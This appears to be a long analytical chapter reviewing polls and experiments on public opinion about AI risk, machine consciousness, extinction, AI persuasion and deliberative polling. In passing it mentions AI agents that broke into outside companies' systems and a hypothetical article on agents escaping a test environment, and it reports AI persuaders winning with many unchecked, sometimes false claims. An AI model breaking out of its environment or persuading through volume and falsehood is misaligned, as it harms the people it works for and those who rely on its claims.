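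A poll's sponsor can choose which questions to ask, what alternatives to offer and which answers to publicise, and so get a favourable result without inventing data. The AI Policy Institute, which tries to inform policymakers about the risks of advanced AI, polled 1,007 likely voters in June. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The question, as reported, did not mention any drawback, so it is hard to see why anyone would say no. The poll would have been more informative if people had also heard that guaranteeing an off switch might delay useful systems by several years.

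Another problem is agreement bias, where some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, perhaps to be polite or because agreeing takes less effort. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation, and the polling group Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. In each state at least 60% agreed that AI "could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026).

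To measure agreement bias here, a pollster could read the statement to half the sample and its opposite, that AI will never pose such a risk, to the other half. Suppose 62% agreed with the first version and 50% with the second. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% of people would apparently agree with whichever version they heard. A better estimate of concern would then be lower than 62%.

Pollsters can reduce this bias by making people choose between two policies. The AI Policy Institute did so, and respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered. This is better evidence than the answers to the off-switch question, though the institute still chose which alternatives to offer.

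### Party and age

AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's poll at the start of the summer, the gap was only 5 points. Between the two polls, President Trump came out against slowing AI down, and Republican voters may have followed him. Differences in method could also explain the change, and with margins of error of several points for each party, two polls are too few to tell. Even after Trump opposed a slowdown, just over half of Republicans thought the pace was too fast.

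Respondents agreed more about priorities. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The two parties hardly differed on either point. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reports. Competition with China is Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown, so this ranking is more informative than the 80% figure alone.

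But respondents could call everything important, and most also wanted the government to grow the economy. They did not have to choose what to do when keeping control of AI would reduce growth or delay a cure, which is the difficult question.

Many people who want the government to act also doubt that it can. In the Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Democrats and Republicans were each trusted by less than a quarter.

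The polls show no such consistent pattern by age. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the pace than people over 60. Fox News found the reverse, and in YouGov's poll people under 45 were more likely than older people to think the pace was about right. On Pew's question about daily life, the youngest and oldest adults were close together in 2026, at 55% and 59%.

### Other countries and experts

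Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, the median share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, and 16% in South Korea. Members of a global citizens' assembly would therefore start out less worried, on the whole, than members of an American one. The countries also differ in how much people trust their governments and in what they have seen AI do, so we can't tell from the survey whether South Koreans have weighed the same risks and found them smaller.

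In another comparison that Pew published in 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the American public. Pew found its experts largely among people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. As with programmers, their optimism may owe something to their careers as well as to their knowledge. On the deficit model, which attributes the gap to knowledge alone, the other 83% of the public need a better explanation of AI.

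Familiarity does not seem to be closing the gap either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably. This fits the finding by Tully, Longoni and Appel that people can be willing to use a technology that frightens them.

### How much the issue mattered in the midterms

After the November elections, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) advised the Senate's new majority in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They wrote that more than half of voters had called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, citing NBC News exit polling in which 56% said so. An exit poll questions people who have just voted, usually as they leave the polling station.

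Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the 56% consists of 23% of voters who called data centres crucial and 33% who called them a major factor. They mention only data centres, and 76% of the same voters opposed a new one in their own community, so the 56% is weaker evidence about AI in general than Hickok and Rotenberg's wording suggests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation, because American networks have long shared their exit polling.

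The Republican polling firm Cygnal reported a very different number. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both numbers can be right. Pollsters call how much an issue matters to people's decisions, compared with other issues, its salience. Imagine 100 voters who all care most about the cost of living and also dislike the data centre planned for their town. All 100 could say data centres were "a major factor" when asked how much the issue mattered, but none would name it when asked for the one issue that decided their vote. The exit poll seems to have asked something like the first question, and Cygnal something like the second.

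People can care about AI even when it is not among their main concerns. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. But people who seldom think about an issue have often not considered the objections to their view. A politician could reasonably conclude that strict AI rules would be popular and that few voters would punish her for not passing them.

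The vote against data centres also has a more local explanation than fear of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which researchers asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres near their homes: 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% higher utility bills, and 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry. That 13% gives some support to Krueger, who read the midterms as a wish for a pause on AI itself, as does the CBS finding that people who think AI does more harm than good also oppose data centres. But the support is weak, because more than twice as many people mentioned environmental concerns such as water.

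### Why the polls say little about reasons

Polls show about as firmly as polls can that American opinion leans toward concern about AI. Pew, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac, CBS and Fox News have different methods and audiences, but each found either more worry than enthusiasm or a majority who thought AI was moving too fast. In March, The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News survey in which 57% of registered voters thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits, and 34% thought the opposite. The concern is greater than sampling error could plausibly explain, and it extends to both parties and every age group.

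The reasons are much less clear. The Los Angeles Times article on the AP-NORC poll includes interviews with a few respondents. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but also mentions the robots in *Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, uses AI to write assignments and is deeply worried about what it does to children. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, fears that it will make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but adds that "the speed doesn't really bother me". A table of percentages would group them into two or three categories.

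Jobs are clearly part of the explanation. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. This is a forecast, though, and respondents who share it may disagree about whether that future would be bad. Someone who hates her job might welcome a world with less work if she still had an income.

In its *FOCUS POLL*, the consultancy Slingshot Strategies tried to understand people's reasons by letting them answer in their own words. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation that makes it hard to know what is true. The largest group, a third of respondents, were concerned but had mixed feelings. Slingshot claims that no multiple-choice question can give real insight into how people feel about AI. This goes too far, because pollsters need fixed questions to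 tell whether concern has risen since 2021. Open answers also have a weakness, since they record what comes to mind first. Someone who writes "jobs" may also think that AI could kill everyone but not mention it.

Even a complete list of worries would leave out most of the normative premises behind them. Owen, Leila and Theusch would all tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, Owen because he gives weight to future generations and Leila because nobody asked for her consent. But they would disagree about specific laws. Strict limits on self-driving trucks would satisfy Theusch without reducing the risk that worries Owen. An international agreement to slow the most powerful systems might satisfy Owen but leave the trucks on the road, and Leila would want to know who had voted for it.

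A pollster could separate them with one or two further questions. The pollster could ask people who say "too fast" whether they would still want a slowdown if it delayed important cures by five years, and what would change their minds. Many would be considering this for the first time, with perhaps ten seconds to answer.

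## Surveys on machine consciousness, extinction and future generations

Psychologists have asked the public some of the philosophical questions about AI, including whether a chatbot can feel anything, whether it would matter morally if it could, and how much worse it would be if everyone died than if nearly everyone did. The psychologist Lucius Caviola co-wrote many of the studies, and most recruited respondents through Prolific, so other teams should repeat them with other samples.

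### Is ChatGPT conscious?

*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) examined whether people think AI could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. According to Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, a third of participants denied that ChatGPT had any capacity for such experiences, and two-thirds said it might have some. The median rating was 16 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much).

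The headline of the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* continues "Most people say yes", while Caviola treats the same result as evidence of scepticism. The headline is based on counting every rating above zero as a yes, so a 2 counts as much as a 90. Half of the participants gave a rating of 16 or less, so people above the midpoint of the scale were not a majority. A rating of 16 is also hard to interpret, because it could come from someone who thinks ChatGPT has faint feelings or from someone who thinks it almost certainly has none.

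A yes-or-no question gives different results. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds and animals, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey repeatedly since 2021. Sentience usually means the capacity for good or bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. The survey showed people a definition, then asked whether any existing AI is sentient. *Perceptions of sentient AI and other digital minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. It also reports that Americans attributed more of a mind to AI, and showed more moral concern for it, in 2023 than in 2021. For the 2024 wave, the Sentience Institute surveyed 1,099 adults recruited by the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific, so researchers can check how much the source of respondents affects the results.

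According to the review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, people who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to them. Long conversations may make a chatbot seem conscious, or people who find chatbots lifelike may use them more. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which the same cue in a chatbot's replies made some respondents more inclined to think it conscious and others less.

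### Machines that do not exist yet

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions such as sights and sounds, and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The public's median estimate was a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' figures were 1%, 25% and 70%, but only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part.

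Other respondents had to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level. The public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, whereas answers to the other version of the question suggested a 60% chance by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the version asking for a year did not allow people to answer "never". When they fitted a curve to each person's answers, the date at which the chance reached 50% did not differ significantly between the versions.

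People become much more doubtful when they consider a particular machine. Caviola describes a study in which he and Ali Ladak asked participants to imagine a video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague, Emma, who seems entirely human. Participants then learned that Emma was an AI and that all experts agreed it had real feelings. Even so, 70% attributed more sentience to an ant. Ratings barely rose when participants imagined knowing Emma for a year, or when Emma had a digital copy of a human brain or a lifelike robot body.

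Many participants said that Emma could not feel because it was not biological. This view is close to biological naturalism, and Caviola cites a survey in which only a third of philosophers endorsed functionalism, the main rival view. But participants also had to reject an expert consensus that was part of the story. They may have had a principled objection, or they may have been unable to imagine such a convincing machine, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they would react to a real one.

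Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, and the public's median answer was 67%. Respondents were divided on whether the welfare of an AI with subjective experience should be protected for its own sake. Support for protecting such systems was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build them, and 31% agreed with a government ban.

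Some people are also reluctant to harm a machine that they don't think can suffer. In an experiment by Carter Allen and Caviola, participants could earn more money by "harming" a chatbot, which then described its pain and begged them to stop. The pleading raised their average rating of its capacity to suffer only from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100. Yet they harmed it in an average of only about 1.8 of 3 rounds, and many said that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character.

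### How a society might divide

Caviola outlines three ways societies could respond to machines that seem sentient. Most people may go on denying that machines can feel, partly because AI rights would be expensive for companies and consumers. Alternatively, people may slowly come to accept machine sentience as they form friendships with chatbots. In the third scenario, people remain confused and divided, and the dispute becomes as politicised as abortion.

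In Ladak and Caviola's research, 44% thought AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. Fewer people ruled it out in a 2023 AIMS report, where 24% called AI sentience impossible, 38% were unsure and 38% called it possible. These figures show disagreement but not polarisation, which would require people to hold firm views and divide into opposing camps. With about a third of people unsure, there may still be time for a calmer discussion.

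Mistakes in either direction about machine sentience could be serious. A society that wrongly believed its machines were sentient might reject safety measures as "brainwashing", or give the machines rights that they then used against people. If the machines were sentient and society denied it, they might suffer on an enormous scale, since companies could run billions of copies. People advised to "be cautious" therefore still don't know which mistake to guard against.

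To prevent polarisation, Caviola recommends humility, openness to rival theories, thinking in probabilities and deference to experts. He also suggests that a citizens' assembly could hear from experts and work towards a compromise, and that companies should design AI systems that do not mislead people about whether the systems are sentient.

Deferring to experts is difficult when they disagree. In the book *AI and Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that "the experts do not know", and that society will not know either. If he is right, a citizens' assembly could not find out whether a machine suffers, but it could still recommend how much protection to give a machine that might suffer, because that question is largely normative.

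### Losing most people and losing everyone

Many philosophers who work on existential risk think that extinction would be far worse than any disaster from which humanity could recover. Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to bring out this view, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted it for surveys. Respondents compared three outcomes:

- A: There is no catastrophe.
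- B: A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference between A and B was greater than the difference between B and C. In a world of 8 billion people, B kills 6.4 billion, and C also kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Ruth counts only people alive now, so she should say the first difference is greater. Owen also counts future generations, so he should say the second is greater, because humanity can recover from B but not from C.

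Most respondents agreed with Ruth. To find out why, Schubert and colleagues randomly gave some of them other versions of the outcomes.

| Version of the question | UK: B to C is the greater difference | US: B to C is the greater difference |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes as above | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
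| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to make people think less about the immediate victims. They mostly had the expected effect, but the sterility result was not statistically significant in the United States. The reminder was that humanity could recover from B and have a long future but would have no future after C. People could have worked this out for themselves, yet the reminder roughly doubled the share who chose the second difference. The utopia version gave people the new information that the future would be free of war, crime and sadness, so it was reasonable for them to answer differently.

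However, the reminder was one-sided, because it drew attention to the future without mentioning the 6.4 billion deaths in B. Some respondents may also have guessed which answer the researchers expected. A fairer test would include a version with a reminder about the victims and another with a reminder about both the victims and the future. Even with the reminder, half of the British respondents and three-fifths of the Americans thought the first difference was greater, so forgetting about the future cannot fully explain Ruth's view.

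In a separate American survey, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. A positive answer would support Owen's argument. The average was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4, so the public as a whole did not clearly take either side.

### Settled views and answers formed on the spot

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked the same people several related questions, so their answers can be checked for consistency. In one American survey, 66% said that extinction within 100 years would be bad, 27% said neither good nor bad, and 7% said good. But when they rated how bad it would be, 74% chose a point above the middle of the scale. At least 7% must therefore have declined to call extinction bad and then rated it fairly bad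 or worse.

Answers about priorities were even less consistent. In another American survey, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, while the median chance they said would justify that priority was 30%. For 71% of them, the required chance was higher than their own estimate. Since 63% and 71% add up to 134%, at least a third of respondents called extinction the highest priority but gave figures implying that it was not. When a different group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

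The researchers also tried to change the answers by having some participants first consider a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median probability at which they would make extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues. Another group had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. The training did not change their priorities either, though their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people without it.

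Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. This fits the experiments, but the two untrained groups gave quite different answers on the same scale from −3 to +3. One averaged 0.54, leaning towards extinction prevention, and the other averaged −0.68, leaning towards the other issues. The two surveys asked their questions in different orders, which may explain part of the gap.

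The best way to tell settled views from answers formed on the spot is to question the same people again. Suppose 20% of a sample say an existing AI is sentient, and 20% say so again a month later. Nearly everyone who said yes the first time will say yes again if their views are settled, but only about a fifth will if people are answering more or less at random. The national figure would be 20% both times in either case, so polling a new sample each time cannot reveal the difference.

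Researchers could also give people the best arguments on both sides before the second interview. Someone who had never considered future generations might change her answer after hearing about them and keep the new answer for months. She would have formed her first answer on the spot, but it might still have expressed a lasting concern for the people who would die.

### What people can already do without lessons

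The reminder's effect gives some support to the claim that people need help with philosophical questions, because many respondents had overlooked something that mattered to them once they read about it. But the reminder was only a few sentences long, so a good briefing might be enough. Expected value training, the closest thing in these studies to a philosophy lesson, did not raise the priority of extinction. This does not count against teaching philosophy, because a student could fully understand the method and still reject it, as Leila does when it means weighing one person's life against another's.

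People also make several philosophical distinctions without much prompting. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) note that people's judgements about whether a model has experiences are distinct from their judgements about its intelligence. Participants in the harm experiment gave reasons based on character that a philosopher would recognise. Coleman and colleagues listed possible reasons why extinction would be bad, and respondents strongly supported those based on the loss of human progress, the duty to future generations and the pain of those who die.

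Most of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. A majority of the AI researchers did not think so for any of the abilities in the survey. Someone who holds the public's view and then meets a competent AI therapist will have to conclude that it has subjective experience or give up that view. A short philosophy lesson could raise this problem before the person becomes attached to the therapist.

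## Experiments on what changes people's minds about AI risk

In the extinction survey, researchers randomly chose which participants read the reminder about humanity's long-term future, so they could attribute the change in answers to the reminder. Other researchers have used random assignment to test the effects of headlines about AI and conversations with chatbots.

### How a survey experiment identifies a cause

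A simple version has four steps:

1. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 people and ask them some background questions.
2. A computer assigns each person at random to one of two groups.
3. The treatment group reads a text, such as an article about AI agents that escaped a test environment. The control group reads nothing, or something unrelated.
4. Everyone answers the same questions, and the researchers compare the two averages.

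Random assignment spreads worriers, programmers and pensioners roughly evenly between the groups, along with every trait that nobody thought to measure. If the treatment group ends up clearly more worried, the article is the likely cause. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of s, chance alone will produce a gap larger than

1.96 × s × √(2/n)

only about one time in 20. For 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 2.5 on a ten-point scale, that limit is 0.22 points. A difference between averages of 6.0 and 6.3 would therefore probably be real, though small.

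A control group's task can itself affect people's views. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots influence policy views, the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about travel. Half of the policy topics concerned chatbots, so simply using one might have taught the control group something relevant.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey, without a control group, at a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and nobody raised it. The talk probably did change the newcomers' minds, since little else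 happened to them that evening. But they had chosen to come, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. A control group at a talk on another subject would have helped to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked twice.

### Whether stories of extinction distract people

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

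Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms and a third only about benefits, while the control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

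The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower ratings of immediate harms. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, the headlines lowered the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would appear to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third and largest study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance.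 Its published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, but any distraction caused by a few headlines seems to be small.

Participants also don't have to choose between harms when they rate them. Someone can give every harm a nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the result as evidence against individuals being distracted, but says it doesn't settle the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

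One version of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. This would also be hard to demonstrate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

### Slogans and question wordings

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall.

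This method makes people choose between messages, so respondents can't call everything important. But it measures which message people prefer, and there was no control group, so it can't show that any message changed a mind or led anyone to act. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. The highest-scoring message might therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

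Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups that want stronger public demand for AI regulation, and they recommend building that demand on everyday worries. This is a poor way to find out what people think about existential risk, though it may be effective politics. Ron Theusch, the truck driver worried about self-driving trucks, could join such a campaign without hearing the argument that persuaded its organisers.

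Question wording can matter as much as the message. In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute described government oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The survey also found that 57% wanted to ban a local data centre if it would otherwise operate under no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if it would otherwise have mandatory safeguards. The second question offers a better alternative to a ban, so someone could reasonably answer the two differently without being swayed by the wording, though the institute presents them as two framings of the same ban. The range for oversight is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to quote a single figure, although a majority supported every version.

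### Conversations with a persuasive machine

A chatbot can tailor its argument to one person and answer their objections. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o shifted British adults' political opinions 41% more than a fixed message written by AI did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested whether AI could also be more persuasive than skilled humans. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

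| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the individual human persuaders reliably did better than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

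AI's main advantage seems to be volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasive success very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

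Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

This matters because people increasingly learn about AI from AI. Suppose Leila, who objects that nobody asked for her consent to AI development, spends 15 minutes with a chatbot whose operator has told it to argue against a slowdown. It gives her 37 claims about cures, competition with China and safety research. Afterwards she is more favourable to fast development and says she has learned a great deal. She may have, but her change of mind and her feeling of having learned are weak evidence that she did. The chatbot may also have persuaded her with facts about other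 things, without ever addressing her objection about consent.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. Those companies have an obvious stake in the debate over the pace of AI. But the study tested AI instructed to persuade, and a chatbot asked for both sides of a question may behave quite differently. Some of the models were also more accurate than the human persuaders, so someone who would otherwise rely on campaign leaflets could end up better informed.

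A warning may offer some protection against AI persuasion. In the experiments behind *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomly chosen participants read a general warning before talking to an AI that was trying to change their views. In one study, another group also learned about that AI's motives. The intervention helped protect participants, which is encouraging for brief forms of AI literacy, since just labelling messages as AI-generated does not seem to help. But resistance is valuable only if it depends on the quality of the argument, and someone who has learned to ignore a chatbot even when it is right is harder to persuade but no better at judging arguments.

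### Concern, knowledge and reasoning

Discussions of these experiments often conflate three outcomes that can change independently. Suppose someone reads about the OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies' systems in July 2026.

- **Concern** is how worried she is afterwards, or how strongly she supports a slowdown.
- **Factual knowledge** is whether she can say what the agents did and how the company found out.
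- **Quality of reasoning** is whether she can explain why the incident does or does not tell us much about stronger models, and which value judgement takes her from the incident to a policy.

A frightening article could raise her concern without affecting the other two. A good briefing could improve those two without changing her concern, and a researcher who had measured only concern would record that the briefing had failed.

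Most of the research measures the first outcome or something near it. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes, including beliefs about risks, feelings towards AI and whether people signed a petition, but did not score people's reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues mainly measured agreement and donations. A survey experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, did examine factual knowledge about AI and automation, alongside beliefs about their economic effects. Reasoning takes more work to measure because someone has to read and mark the answers.

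*Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) argues that a lack of education about AI is one of the greatest drivers of fear that it threatens humanity's existence, but does not test this claim experimentally. Hilliard and Kazim work for a company that sells AI governance services. If the claim is right, teaching people facts about AI should raise their knowledge and lower their concern.

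The evidence from people who received information does not support Hilliard's claim. At Harvard, newcomers became more worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read texts on AI safety showed a slight trend towards more concern, but it was too weak to establish an effect. However, these materials mostly argued that AI is dangerous, so they are not a fair test of the claim. A balanced textbook might make readers less worried, or make some more worried and others less.

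### One-sided messages, paid readers and fading effects

In most of these studies, each participant sees only one side of the argument. Each treatment group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read five headlines with the same slant, while a voter in 2026 might hear Amodei call for a slower pace and President Trump reject it later the same day. The two messages could cancel out, or the first could make the second less convincing. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants to receive both messages, in either order.

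The participants were also paid for their attention. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would argue about policy with a stranger for that long without being paid. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of reading or discussing a message. Publishing it has a smaller effect, because most of the audience will scroll past.

These effects fade over time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that 36% to 42% of the shift from conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half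 months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single short conversation could decide a close vote if it reached enough people. Many people now talk to chatbots every week, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or whether people would stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for further research.

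## Measured effects of deliberation on opinions about AI

James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to find out what people think after they have heard several sides of an issue and discussed them with one another. According to Democracy Technologies, organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. An ordinary poll records what the public thinks now, while *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the aim of a deliberative poll as a picture of "what the entire public would think under good conditions". Deciding which conditions count as good requires a value judgement.

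### How a deliberative poll measures change

1. A polling firm surveys a random sample of the population on its opinions and knowledge.
2. Organisers invite part of the sample to an event, often lasting a weekend. The rest form a control group, whose members only fill in the surveys.
3. Participants receive a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it for balance.
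4. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
5. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
6. Participants and controls take the survey again.

Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 51% to 55% among controls. The estimated effect of the event is

(62 − 50) − (55 − 51) = 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points.

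Subtracting the control group's 4-point change from the participants' change gives what statisticians call a difference in differences. The controls might have changed their opinions because of the news, or because they thought about the question after the first survey. The subtraction assumes that participants would have changed by the same amount if they had not deliberated.

The 8-point estimate also has a margin of error. In a hypothetical study with 400 participants and 400 controls, if 20% of participants start supporting the proposal and 8% stop, while 12% of controls start and 8% stop, the margin is about 6.7 points. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 points. Members of the same discussion group also influence each other. If 5% of the variation in opinion change is between groups of ten, the 400 participants provide about as much information as 276 independent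 ones, and the margin grows to 7.5 points.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta sponsored a deliberative poll on 28 and 29 October 2023 about the principles that AI chatbots should follow. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 controls. Participants met by video on a Stanford platform, where software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude.

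The proposals covered issues such as where chatbots should get their information, whether they should be allowed to offend people, how human they should seem and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One of the largest shifts in opinion was against letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them.

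| Country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

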